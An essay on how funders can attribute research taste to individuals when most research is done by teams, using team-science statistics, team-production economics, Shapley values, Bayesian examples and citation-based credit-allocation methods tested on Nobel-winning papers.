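# Attributing research taste to individuals when research is done by teams and labs

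## Research taste, team science and the case for funding people

Research taste is the judgment a researcher uses in the open-ended choices of a project: which problem to work on, which approach to try, which anomaly to pursue, and when to stop. In person-based funding, a foundation or government agency funds a researcher instead of a specific project. The researcher is free to choose projects and change them, so the funder is betting mostly on taste. Reviewers of a project grant can criticise its plan, but a funder backing a person has little more than a record of earlier work from which to guess how well that person will choose next time.

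Most research records now consist of joint work, though. A paper with nine authors is good evidence that the nine could produce the result together, but it seldom shows which of them made the important choices.

### What the term covers

AI researchers use "research taste" in a broad sense and a narrow one. In the broad sense, taste is the judgment a researcher uses whenever a project reaches a decision with no obvious right answer. The most visible such decision is which problem to work on, but researchers also have to decide whether a strange bump in a plot is a finding or a bug, whether an experiment would distinguish between two explanations, whether three weeks without progress mean that the idea is bad, and which of a dozen results should be the centre of the paper. Some of this judgment is gut feeling, and some is knowledge the researcher could spell out about how the systems under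 study work and what other people have tried. On this view people mostly learn taste, but they learn some parts faster than others, because a researcher finds out about a bad experiment design within days but may need months or years to find out about a bad choice of problem.

The narrow sense of research taste covers little beyond the choice of problem. In *Practicing AI research*, Jason Wei splits research into four skills (conceiving and selecting ideas, designing and executing experiments, writing the paper, and maximising its impact) and uses the phrase "research taste" only for the first. Wei calls experiment design "typically straightforward", which is nearly the opposite of the broad view. Wei also keeps some of the everyday meaning of taste as preference, saying that people should do the kind of research that fulfils them, although some tastes lead to more impact than others.

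The sense of taste a funder adopts affects how hard it is to trace a result to a person. If taste is only the choice of problem, the funder has one decision to trace, which was usually made early, and a few people may remember who made it. In the broad sense, taste may cover dozens of decisions, made over a year or more and possibly by different people. Unfortunately, the broad sense fits person-based funding better, because the grant pays for all the later decisions too. Someone who picks a good problem and then spends two years mistaking noise for results was a poor choice for the grant.

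Even in the narrow sense, taste is not purely an individual trait. Wei reports that working closely with a very successful researcher helped him develop his own taste, because such people take no interest in incremental ideas, and he says that strong collaborators push a researcher towards great topics. So a researcher's good run of problem choices may be partly due to their collaborators.

### The premise of funding people

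The slogan for this kind of funding, "people not projects", comes from the computer scientist Alan Kay. *Fund people, not projects*, a note on Andy Matuschak's website, quotes Kay's 2004 speech accepting the Charles Stark Draper Prize, an engineering award. Kay called the principle a cornerstone of the success of ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. He said the two organisations had two main thresholds, self-motivation and ability, and cultivated people "whose doings were likely to be highly interesting and important". Conventional oversight of such people was unnecessary and not really possible, he said, since even their peers found the work hard to review.

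Kay's phrase about likely doings is a forecast about a person, based on an argument he leaves mostly implicit. In that argument, research results depend on choices that no plan can settle in advance, and some people keep making those choices better than others even when the problem changes. Past choices are therefore evidence about future ones, so a funder who has found a good judge of problems does best to give that person the money and let them make the choices.

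Each step of the argument is open to doubt. Kay cites two famous successes but does not compare them with organisations that hired on the same principle and produced little. Matuschak cautions that the strategy may not always be the best one and probably varies by research area. Taste may also fail to carry over between fields, in which case a record in one is weaker evidence about the next than it seems. Even if the whole argument is right, the funder still needs a record of *this person's* choices. A research manager who sees people every day can watch them make those choices, but an outside funder mostly sees papers.

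Betting on people is tempting in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, act as their developers and users intend. Much of this research is done by teams inside AI labs, the companies that develop the most advanced models. Some results are quick to check. For example, a method for detecting flaws in a model can be tested on a flaw planted there deliberately. Other results take much longer to check, because nobody can fully test whether a way of supervising today's models will work on a much stronger model until the stronger model exists. A funder who cannot wait that long has to rely on somebody's judgment about which directions are worth pursuing. But the long wait also makes people with good judgment harder to identify, because few of their big choices have had time to turn out well or badly.

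### The growth of teams

*The increasing dominance of teams in production of knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) is the best-known measurement of the shift to joint work. It covers 19.9 million papers from five decades and 2.1 million US patents, and counts any paper or patent with more than one listed author or inventor as the work of a team. In the social sciences, teams wrote 17.5% of papers in 1955 and 51.5% in 2000. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years. Expensive equipment cannot fully explain the shift, because mathematics needs hardly any and its share of team papers still rose from 19% to 57%. The arts and humanities were the exception, with single authors still writing over 90% of papers.

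Wuchty and his co-authors also found that by 2000 a team paper in science and engineering received on average 2.1 times as many citations as a solo paper, up from 1.7 times in 1955. The gap was wider among papers with at least 1,000 citations. In the 1950s the most cited papers in science tended to come from people working alone, but by the end of the period they came from teams. Citations measure attention, which is only loosely related to quality. But a funder looking for signs of taste would naturally look at the results that attract attention, and those are now mostly joint.

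The trend continued after that study. Times Higher Education reported that single-author publications fell from 21.4% of the Scopus database in 2001 to 10.8% in 2017. Computer science went further than most fields. *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (Pei, Yang and Wu, 2025) cites earlier studies that put the share of solo papers in the 2010s at 50% in sociology, 26% in economics and 7% in computer science. One of those studies, Ryu's *The Demise of Single-Authored Publications in Computer Science* (2020), describes solo papers in the field as still important but steadily losing importance. *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) reports that 99% of recent papers at the three leading conferences in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text and speech, have more than one author.

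These teams are usually modest in size. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, found an average of 3.5 authors per article in computer science, 5.7 in medicine, 2.5 in mathematics and 1.5 in philosophy, across 17 million articles from 2000 to 2024. A funder who reads a typical computer science paper is therefore choosing among only three or four people, but the paper may include no information about which of them decided what.

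The trend has recently reversed. Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, measured the share of single-author papers on arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and some neighbouring fields post papers, often before journal publication. The share fell every year from 20.6% in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024, then rose to 11.2% in 2025 and 17.0% in the third quarter of 2026. It rose in all eight of arXiv's main subject categories. In computer science it rose by about 0.9 percentage points in 2025 and another 2 in the first months of 2026.

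Contaldi (2026) found the same change in trend using a different method, sampling author lists each month from papers not listed under computer science. The table shows Contaldi's latest monthly figures beside the older field shares that Pei and colleagues collected. The two sets come from different sources and kinds of publication, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Field | Papers with a single author | Earlier level | Source |
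|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 37.7% (September 2026) | 28.8% (2022–25 average) | Contaldi |
| Experimental particle physics | 19.9% (September 2026) | 23.6% (2022–25 average) | Contaldi |
| Quantitative biology | 16.9% (September 2026) | 11.7% (2022–25 average) | Contaldi |
| Condensed matter physics | 11.8% (September 2026) | 7.6% (2022–25 average) | Contaldi |
| Sociology | 50% (2010s) | – | Pei and colleagues |
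| Economics | 26% (2010s) | – | Pei and colleagues |
| Computer science | 7% (2010s) | – | Pei and colleagues |

The figure for experimental particle physics looks odd, since the field is known for collaborations with thousands of members. Part of the explanation is probably that one person often writes on behalf of a collaboration, or that the collaboration's name is the only entry in the author field. Alsudais checked for such entries and found that they made up only 1.3% to 2.7% of solo papers across arXiv, but they are presumably concentrated in physics.

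The most obvious possible explanation for the reversal is AI, which can now do much of the coding, analysis and drafting that co-authors used to do. In *Return of the solo author*, Matsui (2026) compared the trend in solo authorship before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, across 26 fields in OpenAlex, a large open index of publications. The trend shifted upward by a statistically significant amount in 22 of the 26 fields, although in many of them the decline only slowed. The shift was largest in fields where co-authors mostly write, code and run statistics, and weak or absent in fields where they operate instruments.

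The evidence conflicts on when the change began. The solo share on arXiv fell faster in 2024 than in any of the previous four years, which is hard to reconcile with a turn in late 2022. Contaldi puts the break in mathematics and condensed matter in the last months of 2025, around the time companies released AI models that could work for long stretches with little supervision. None of the three studies shows that AI caused the change, and all three say so. For a funder, the cause matters less than the scale. Even in the third quarter of 2026, about five in six arXiv papers had more than one author.

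### Work, credit and judgment

Contaldi's own paper is a good reason to doubt that even the new solo papers give clean evidence about individuals. Contaldi is the only named author, but an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, retrieved the data, ran the statistics, made the figures and wrote the first draft in under four hours. Contaldi specified the questions, reviewed the analysis and had some 60 interactions with the model. The judgment was probably mostly Contaldi's, but a reader cannot tell who thought of using experimental particle physics as a comparison group, which was one of the better ideas in the paper.

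When people ask whose result something is, they often combine at least three questions: who did the work, who gets the credit, and whose judgment produced the result.

Work, meaning the hours at the keyboard or the bench, leaves traces. Pei and colleagues used the personal shortcuts that scientists define when they typeset papers to estimate who had written which parts. First authors concentrated on methods and results, while last authors, usually the senior ones, concentrated on introductions and discussions. Pei and colleagues read this as a split between technical and conceptual labour. That seems fair, but writing the introduction is different from choosing the question, and a senior author may write the introduction for a project that a student thought up.

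Credit is the recognition that other people give, and it can go to someone who did little. Cunningham and colleagues divided each paper equally among its authors and found that output per author had declined even as the number of papers grew. They suspect this is partly due to "gift" authorship, the listing of people who contributed little, though they allow that large collaborations may simply take more effort. Credit can also miss someone who did a lot. Matsui points out that unlisted contributors have long been common. Credit also tends to go to people who are already well known, which sociologists call the Matthew effect.

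Judgment is harder to see than reputation or output. Suppose a team of six at an AI lab spends a year building a detector for deceptive answers from a language model. An engineer writes most of the code, and the team lead, who is well known in the field, gives the talks. In the fourth month, a junior member notices that the detector is responding to the length of the answers rather than to deception, and persuades the others to throw out the data and start again. Without that decision, the published result would have been false. A funder who goes by reputation would back the lead, and one who counts lines of code would back the engineer, so both would overlook the junior member. But the lead may well have picked the problem. If so, the judgment behind the result came from at least two people.

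A key decision is a choice of this kind, without which the result would have come much later or not at all. Attribution, as distinct from credit, is the finding that a particular person's decisions caused all or part of a joint result. Person-based funding depends on attribution because the funder is paying for decisions the person has yet to make. Work and credit are useful to the funder mainly as clues. Public records hold a great deal about who wrote the papers and who won recognition but very little about who made the decisions, so these are the clues available.

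## Why a joint result says little about one person's judgment

Economists have studied this problem as a question about pay. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz describe two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Anyone can weigh what the pair loads in a day, but no one can tell from the weight how much each man contributed. What one man's effort adds depends on how hard the other is lifting, so the total is not the sum of two separate outputs. This is complementarity, meaning that one person's input is worth more when another's is present.

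Alchian and Demsetz proposed that a supervisor who cannot measure what each worker adds watch the inputs instead, such as how hard each person is working. They allowed that this works better for some jobs than others. A supervisor can direct dock workers in detail without loading any trucks, but directing a lawyer in the same detail would come close to preparing the case. Research decisions are even harder to supervise this way. To tell whether a colleague was right to drop a line of experiments, a supervisor would need to know most of what the colleague knew.

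A later reply, *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams*, distinguishes two obstacles to finding what each person adds. Sometimes the figures exist but are hard to obtain, and better records would help. When there is synergy between the inputs, individual contributions cannot be separated even in principle. If two men can lift a crate only together, removing either one means it doesn't get loaded at all, and even a complete film of the loading would not show how much of the result to credit to each.

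### What employers can and cannot infer

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved a theorem about how this difficulty affects incentives. In his model, each team member chooses how much effort to make, effort is a burden to the person making it, and everyone sees only the total output. The members share all of that output by a rule that depends only on the total. Under fairly mild assumptions, no such rule makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium, meaning that no member would gain by changing their own effort. Border's (2004) lecture notes, also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, work through the proof.

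Suppose three people are working at the efficient level, where a little more effort costs about as much as it adds. If one of them slacks slightly, that person saves $10 worth of effort and output falls by $10. To deter this, the rule has to cost the slacker at least $10. But a missing $10 looks the same whoever caused it, so all three have to lose $10 each, a total of $30, even though output fell by only $10.

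The theorem doesn't apply if an outside owner promises everyone a bonus when the output reaches a target and keeps the money when it falls short. Each bonus has to more than make up for the recipient's effort, and the bonuses have to total less than the value of the output. The members then have a reason to work, even though nobody finds out who slacked. So an employer can, in principle, run a productive team for years without learning who contributed what, and a funder can't assume that the employer knows.

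Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, found that incentive contracts can be more efficient for small teams than for large ones when the employer sees only joint output. Presumably one person's effort is harder to tell from noise when many other people also affect the result.

Taste differs from effort because people cannot simply decide to have better judgment. A second model of Holmstrom's, described in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2016), is closer to the funder's problem. In it, a worker's output depends on ability, effort and luck, none of which employers can observe. Employers infer higher ability from higher output and offer higher wages the next time. The model has only one worker, though, and a funder looking at a team's paper also has to allow for everyone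 else's ability, effort and luck.

The same document explains Holmstrom's informativeness principle, under which an additional signal is useful if it gives an employer who already knows the output more information about what the worker did. This includes signals about luck. If every team that tried a certain technique in a given year got good results, a funder should read less into any one of them. But the Academy also warns against rewarding whatever happens to be measurable. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may teach to the test and neglect curiosity, which is harder to score. A funder who rewarded some visible sign of judgment would probably get more of that sign, but not necessarily more judgment.

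Ordinary teams face these difficulties too. Furman and Gaule (2013), in *A Review of Economic Perspectives on Collaboration in Science*, report that economists explain scientific collaboration largely by complementarity. As knowledge accumulates, each researcher masters a smaller share of it, so more problems need people who know different things. Researchers therefore have the most reason to collaborate when their contributions are hardest to separate. Furman and Gaule also note that few studies in the economics of science had directly examined each researcher's intellectual input.

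### Dividing a result among three people

Even if we knew what every possible version of a team would have produced, we would still have to choose a formula for dividing credit for the result. Suppose A proposes the problem, B runs the experiments and C builds the infrastructure they run on. Together they produce a result worth 100 on some scale. A and B without C would produce a rougher version worth 60. Every other subset would produce nothing.

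One natural measure is each person's counterfactual contribution, which Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes as the value of the world with the person minus its value without them. Without A there is no result, so A's contribution is 100, and so is B's. Without C the result falls to 60, so C's contribution is 40. These contributions add up to 240, but the result is worth only 100. The EA Forum's *Shapley values*, an explanatory page on a discussion site for effective altruists, attributes this double counting to people overlooking what would happen if the others did not cooperate. Here, A and B are each credited with 100 on the assumption that the other takes part.

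The Shapley value avoids the double counting. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines it by imagining that the members join in a random order, with every order equally likely. Each member receives the average of what they add on joining. In the example there are six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
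| A, C, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 43.3 | 43.3 | 13.3 |

The averages sum to 100, apart from rounding. Shapley notes that this is the only division in which members in identical positions get the same share, the shares add up to the whole, and a person's shares in two separate ventures can be added together. Sempere, who admits to "enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship", recommends it over counterfactuals for cases with several contributors. That seems right for sharing out a result that already exists. But someone deciding what to do next needs to know what would change if they acted, and a careful counterfactual shows that more directly.

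Neither number measures taste. A and B score equally on both, although A chose the problem and B did not. If A and B had swapped roles, neither number would have changed, because the calculation uses only the totals for different combinations of people, which don't show who decided what.

A's counterfactual contribution and Shapley value also depend on what B and C would have done without A, which an outsider is unlikely to know. Suppose they would have picked up a standard problem and produced a result worth 80. A's counterfactual contribution then drops from 100 to 20, and A's Shapley value from 43.3 to 16.7, even though A proposed the same problem for the same reasons and the team got the same result.

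Shapley's examples show that a person's Shapley value can have little to do with their judgment. In one, a landlord owns a cornfield and does no work, while landless peasants supply the labour. If each of three peasants adds the same amount to the crop, the landlord's share is half, because nothing grows without the land. The manager who controls a lab's computers is in a similar position. In another example, people own single gloves, and only a pair is worth anything. With one right glove and one left glove, each owner gets half of the dollar a pair sells for. If a second left glove is added, the right glove's owner gets about 67 cents and each left glove's owner gets about 17, though the original gloves are no better or worse. In the same way, hiring a second experimenter could lower the first one's Shapley value without affecting the quality of that person's decisions.

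Another, more practical obstacle is that the calculation for three people requires a value for each of seven possible teams, and we observe only one of them. For a paper with nine authors, it would require 511 values.

A funder does not need to divide a joint result into individual shares. Even where synergy makes those shares meaningless, it can still be true that one collaborator chose the problem. A funder who knows this can ask how much evidence the project's success provides about that person's taste.

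### How much one success is worth

Suppose a funder is considering a researcher, X, and thinks there is a 20% chance that X has good taste. Each project depends on one key decision. A project has a 30% chance of success if someone with good taste made that decision, and a 10% chance otherwise. These numbers are invented, but they reflect the fact that research projects often fail despite good judgment and sometimes succeed without it.

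If the funder knows that X made the key decision, one success raises the probability that X has good taste from 20% to about 43%. The chance that X has good taste and the project succeeds is 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.06. The chance that X lacks it and the project succeeds is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. The total chance of success is therefore 0.14, and 0.06 divided by 0.14 is about 43%.

Now suppose the paper has five authors, each equally likely to have made the decision, and each of the other four also has a 20% chance of having good taste. When one of the others decides, the project succeeds with probability 0.14, whether or not X has good taste. If X has good taste, the overall chance of success is a fifth of 0.3 plus four fifths of 0.14, which is 0.172. If X lacks it, the chance is 0.132. Because these chances are so close, a success raises the funder's estimate that X has good taste only from 20% to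 25%.

| People who might have made the key decision | Estimate for X after one success | Successes needed to match one attributable success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 1 |
| 2 | 31% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 25% | 4.2 |
| 10 | 22% | 8.0 |

With five possible deciders, just over four joint successes provide as much evidence as one success that the funder can trace to X. Few researchers have four major successes with four different teams, and a funder looking for promising people early in their careers will meet hardly any.

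The example assumes that taste is either good or not, that the funder knows the probabilities, that each project has a single key decision, and that X's taste does not affect the chance that X is the one who decides. The last assumption may be too pessimistic. If colleagues can recognise good judgment and tend to defer to whoever has it, a success on X's team is somewhat better evidence about X than the example suggests.

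A joint success is weaker evidence about X in a selective lab, because strong colleagues could also explain it. If each of the other four has a 60% chance of good taste, and the funder still starts at 20% for X, the team succeeds more often, but one success now raises the estimate for X only to 23%. It takes about six joint successes to match one attributable to X. The funder might reasonably start higher than 20% if the same lab also selected X, but the evidence for that would be the lab's hiring decision, not the paper.

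The count of just over four also depends on X having new colleagues each time. If the same five people have four successes together, with a random member making the key decision on each project, the estimate rises to 39% for X and for every other member. However many more successes the five have together, their results alone will never give the funder a reason to prefer one of them to another.

### Several decisions in one project

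Research projects rarely depend on a single decision. The team that built the deception detector, for example, had to make at least five kinds of choice. Somebody chose the problem, and somebody chose the approach, perhaps reading the language model's internal activity instead of its text. Somebody with a budget decided that the project deserved the computing time. A junior member persuaded the others to throw out the early data. Finally, somebody had to decide whether the detector had found deception or something that usually accompanies it.

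Five different people could easily have made these choices. The team lead might be excellent at finding problems but too fond of them to abandon one. The person who controls access to the computers may have no ideas about deception but a good sense of which colleagues' requests are worth granting. That is also a kind of taste, though papers rarely show it. Some choices have no clear owner, as when one person half-suggests an experiment at lunch, another objects, and the two end up designing a better one.

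Dividing the choices among several people also weakens the link between any one person's judgment and the result. Suppose a project succeeds only if all five choices are good, and each is good with probability 0.8, independently of the others. About 33% of such projects succeed. If a new member who never picks a bad problem takes over the choice of problem, the figure rises to 41%. Perfect judgment about problems therefore adds about eight successes per hundred projects. A funder who sees three or four projects could not detect that difference from the results alone.

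For a funder, "Did X have good judgment on this project?" is too broad a question, because X may have chosen the approach well and interpreted the results badly. A grant to one person puts more of these choices in that person's hands, and a researcher who has made only one kind of choice is untested in the others.

### The bets that outsiders do not see

Even if outsiders knew exactly who decided what, they would still hear mostly about the projects that worked. Researchers rarely write up ideas they abandoned after two months, and companies have little reason to announce them.

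Suppose X made the key decision on five projects, and the funder hears only about the one that succeeded. Using the earlier numbers, the funder treats it as a single attempt and arrives at 43%. Someone who also knew about the four failures would arrive at 22%, barely above the starting point.

Missing failures also distort comparisons between people. Suppose 100 researchers, 20 of whom have good taste, each make the key decision on five projects. About 17 of the 20 will have at least one success to show, and so will about 33 of the other 80. Roughly two thirds of the researchers with a success therefore lack good taste, even though each of them did make the key decision on a successful project. They are the majority because they outnumbered the researchers with good taste four to one and each had five chances to get lucky.

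A funder could correct for this by finding out how many bets each person made, but people often fail to correct for luck even when they have the data. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites research by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who found that many companies pay their chief executives for gains that came from outside events. Companies with a dominant shareholder, who has more reason to monitor spending, did this less. Correcting for luck is harder for research funders, because abandoned experiments have no public measure comparable to a share price.

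An abandoned project isn't always a failure, because knowing when to stop is part of taste. Someone who drops a bad idea in week three saves the team most of a year, but in the published record that person looks the same as someone who never had an idea. A colleague who stubbornly finishes the bad project may get a paper out of it.

### Judgment that belongs to a group

All of this assumes that good judgment belongs to individuals and that the difficulty is identifying who has it. Some philosophers would disagree. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have gathered and checked all of the evidence alone. He concludes that either people can know things for which only others have the evidence, or the knowledge belongs to the group and not to any one member. Hardwig was writing about knowledge, but a similar argument could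 be made about judgment.

A group can reach a judgment that none of its members holds. Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) shows this with an example about employees voting on workplace safety, and the same thing can happen in research. Suppose three researchers are deciding whether to pursue an anomaly, and agree that they should do so only if it is real, important and within reach of their equipment. The first doubts that it is real, the second doubts that it is important, and the third doubts that they can study it. Each accepts the other two points. Deciding alone, each would drop the anomaly. But if they vote on the three points separately, each point passes by two votes to one, so the group pursues it.

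A group's joint judgment may also be better than that of any one member. Suppose three researchers must judge three points, each is right about each point 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. One researcher working alone gets all three points right 51% of the time. The group, deciding each point by majority vote, does so 72% of the time. A funder who hired one member away on the basis of the group's record would overestimate how often that person gets all three right alone.

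This is a serious objection to reading a team's record as a set of individual records, but individual judgment still matters. The group does well only because its members are right more often than not. If each were right 40% of the time, the group's vote would be right even less often. Colleagues read the same papers and talk to each other all day, so their errors are seldom independent, and the real gain is probably smaller than 21 points. In many research teams, a lead listens to the arguments and then decides without a vote, so much of the judgment may be the lead's. Where the gain does come from how the members combine their views, a funder would do better to back all three, or to find out which one suggested voting on the points separately.

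## Dividing credit by author order and citations

Anyone can look up a paper's authors, their order, and the later papers that cite it. Several methods use this information to assign each author a share of the credit. These methods are cheap, don't require the team's cooperation, and let a funder assess thousands of researchers at once.

### Counting by position

The simplest methods use only the author list. In full counting, every author gets credit for the whole paper, so each receives 1. In equal counting, also called fractional counting, each of n authors receives 1/n. In harmonic counting, the first author gets twice as much as the second, three times as much as the third, and so on. The author in position i receives

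(1/i) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

For a paper with four authors, the sum in the second bracket is about 2.083, which gives these shares:

| Position | Full | Equal | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Second | 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Third | 1 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher with ten four-author papers has a total of 10 under full counting and 2.5 under equal counting. Under harmonic counting, the total is 4.8 for someone who is always first author and 1.2 for someone who is always last. Shen and Barabási (2014) object in *Collective credit allocation in science* that full counting inflates the records of people in large teams and that equal counting dilutes the credit of whoever led the thinking.

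Harmonic counting avoids both problems if authors list themselves in descending order of contribution, as they do in some of the physical sciences. In biology, readers usually give most of the credit to the first and last authors, and the last is often the head of the lab, but the formula gives the last author the least. In experimental particle physics and much of economics, authors appear in alphabetical order, so an economist named Zhao will get 0.12 of the credit for most four-author papers, regardless of how much Zhao contributed.

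If four authors draw lots for their order, each author's harmonic share averages 0.25 over many papers, so the formula only adds noise to equal counting. The formula also conflicts with a note that the first two authors contributed equally, because it gives the first twice as much credit as the second. We could average their two shares and give each of them 0.36. But if the note covers all four authors, averaging gives each of them 0.25, which is the same as equal counting.

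Even an author list in true order of contribution depends on what the team counts as a contribution. *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (2025) includes software among the kinds of work that collaborative science systematically undervalues. The engineer who wrote most of the code for the deception detector might therefore be listed first at one lab and fourth at another.

### Reading credit from citations

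Shen and Barabási wanted a method that works in any field, whatever its customs about author order. They infer whom researchers associate with a result from the other papers those researchers cite alongside it.

To divide the credit for a target paper, they first collect every paper that cites it. They then list all the papers in those reference lists and weight each one by how many times it appears alongside the target. The target goes on the list too, with a weight equal to its total number of citations. Next, they split each paper's weight equally among its authors. Finally, they add up what each of the target's authors has received and divide by the total for all of them, so that the shares sum to 1. Before that last division, the credit of author i is

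cᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ sⱼ

where sⱼ is the weight of paper j. Aᵢⱼ is 1/m if i is one of that paper's m authors, and 0 if i is not an author.

Suppose X, who is new to a field, and Y, who is well known in it, write a paper that ten later papers cite. Five of the ten also cite an earlier paper Y wrote alone, four cite one Y wrote with an outside colleague, and three cite a later paper by X and two others.

| Paper | Weight | Goes to X | Goes to Y |
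|---|---|---|---|
| Target, by X and Y | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Earlier paper by Y alone | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Earlier paper by Y and a colleague | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Later paper by X and two others | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 | 12 |
| Share of credit | | 33% | 67% |

Now suppose ten more papers cite the joint paper. All ten also cite a new paper that X wrote alone, and none cites the three older papers. X's total rises to 21 and Y's to 17, so X's share goes from 33% to 55%, even though what each of them contributed to the joint paper hasn't changed.

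If X and Y had published everything on the topic together, their shares would have stayed at 50% each. The method can distinguish between two collaborators only if at least one of them also publishes without the other. A funder who watches the same five people succeed together again and again has the same problem.

### The Nobel test

Shen and Barabási tested the method on 63 multi-author papers that had led to Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry or medicine, mostly since the mid-1990s. In 51 cases, or 81%, the authors with the largest shares of credit were the ones who had won. Including single-author papers, which have no credit to divide, raises the figure to 86%.

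This is a good result, because a random guess would pick the only laureate on a five-author paper just 20% of the time, and laureates appear in many different positions in author lists. Albert Fert, who shared the 2007 physics prize, was the third of nine authors on his prize-winning paper. The method gave him about a quarter of the credit and split the rest almost evenly among the other eight.

The 12 failures include the 2011 physics prize. Alex Filippenko co-authored both papers behind it, and the method ranked him first on each, although he had not led either project. The method counted each paper as evidence for him on the other. For the same reason, a researcher who is useful to several good teams could look like the leader of all of them.

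The 1997 physics prize honoured Steven Chu for a 1985 paper on cooling atoms with lasers, but Shen and Barabási's method gave his co-author Arthur Ashkin 40% of the credit and Chu 24%. Ashkin had published influential papers on the underlying technology, and people kept citing them together with the 1985 paper. In Nautilus' *The Problem with Scientific Credit*, Barabási puts the initial split at 79% for Ashkin and 5% for Chu. Chu kept publishing on the subject, while Ashkin soon stopped. When Shen and Barabási counted only co-cited papers published after 1985, Chu received more credit than Ashkin. Neither calculation shows who made the key decisions in 1985.

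The best-known disagreement concerns Douglas Prasher, the first person to clone the gene for green fluorescent protein, a jellyfish protein that biologists now use to see where other proteins go inside a cell. The 2008 chemistry prize for this protein went to three other people, but the algorithm put Prasher first. Barabási's group looked for him and found that he had not written a research paper for nearly a decade and was driving a courtesy van for a Toyota dealership in Alabama. Few colleagues had taken his work on the protein seriously, and he gave up his post after a funder turned down his grant proposal. Before leaving, he mailed the gene to two interested researchers, Martin Chalfie and Roger Tsien, who were later two of the three winners.

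Prasher seems to have had the kind of judgment that person-based funders hope to find. He saw what the protein could do before almost anyone else and planned to try it in living organisms, as Chalfie later did. But the algorithm identified him only after other researchers had spent years building on the gene and citing his work, and those citations did not exist when he needed the grant.

Shen and Barabási acknowledge that their method disadvantages young scientists, because citations take time to accumulate. *Solving the cold-start problem in scientific credit allocation* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2021) offers an alternative for recent papers. It uses a "co-citing" network, which presumably connects papers that cite the same earlier work and so is available as soon as a paper appears. On physics papers by Nobel laureates, this method was significantly more accurate than existing algorithms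 applied to new papers. It reduces the delay, but the test still measures whether the method can find people who later became famous.

### Perceived credit

Shen and Barabási say they measure the scientific community's perception of each author's contribution, not the contribution itself. They warn against relying on the algorithm alone and suggest that letters from co-authors could give a very different picture. The algorithm's agreement with Nobel committees is weaker evidence than it looks, because the committees consider the same reputations that shape citations. The algorithm and the committees could both be wrong about whose judgment mattered.

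Dividing credit by citations may undervalue research taste, as the discovery of pulsars suggests. Jocelyn Bell, then a graduate student, noticed an odd signal in the telescope's charts and pursued it. Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, won a share of the 1974 Nobel Prize in Physics, and many physicists thought she should have shared it. Shen and Barabási's credit-allocation algorithm gave Hewish 25.0% and Bell 18.9%, slightly less than the third author. They conclude that the committee's choice matched the credit the community perceived. Even if it did, Bell received a below-average share for deciding that an anomaly was worth pursuing, which is one of the clearest examples of research taste.

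One systematic reason for such errors is the Matthew effect, which the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1968. Merton thought that well-known scientists get extra credit partly because nobody can read everything or remember everyone, so scientists fall back on names they know.

The effect can be larger for co-authored papers, because readers have to guess how to divide the credit. *The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) models a junior and a senior researcher writing together. Readers may credit each according to their expected contribution, give all the credit to the first author, or give it all to the more famous one. If all readers credit only the more famous author, the senior researcher gets all the credit regardless of author order.

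Yang, Ginther and Wu (2025), in *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition*, tried to measure the gap between contribution and credit in 181,289 joint papers. They estimated contributions from typesetting shortcuts, as Pei and colleagues did, and credit with Shen and Barabási's algorithm. On average, contributions were largest for first authors and fell with position in the list, while credit was highest for last authors. In two-person teams, first authors contributed 0.2% more than last authors and received 8% less credit. In six-person teams, they contributed 42% more and received 13% less. An author's career length was a better predictor of who would get the most credit than being the main contributor.

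Part of this result comes from how the study measures credit and contribution, though. Shen and Barabási's method gives people credit for related papers they have already written, and older researchers have written more of them. The study also treats only writing as contribution, so a senior author who chose the problem but never touched the manuscript would count as contributing nothing. Some of the credit that looks undeserved could therefore be deserved, as credit for judgment. The study is good evidence that credit matches writing less closely as teams grow, but weaker evidence that the credit goes to the wrong people.

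Yang and colleagues also examined 683 papers behind Nobel Prizes from 1905 to 2016. The average number of authors per paper rose from 1.5 to 4.5, while the average number of laureates stayed at about 1.1. The share of authors who did not receive the prize therefore rose from 27% to 76%.

### Hiding the names

To isolate the effect of an author's name, we would need to show people the same work with and without the name. Merton told a story in which this happened by accident. A manuscript by the physicist Lord Rayleigh was missing his name, and a committee rejected it as the work of a crank. When the committee learned who had written it, they found merit in it.

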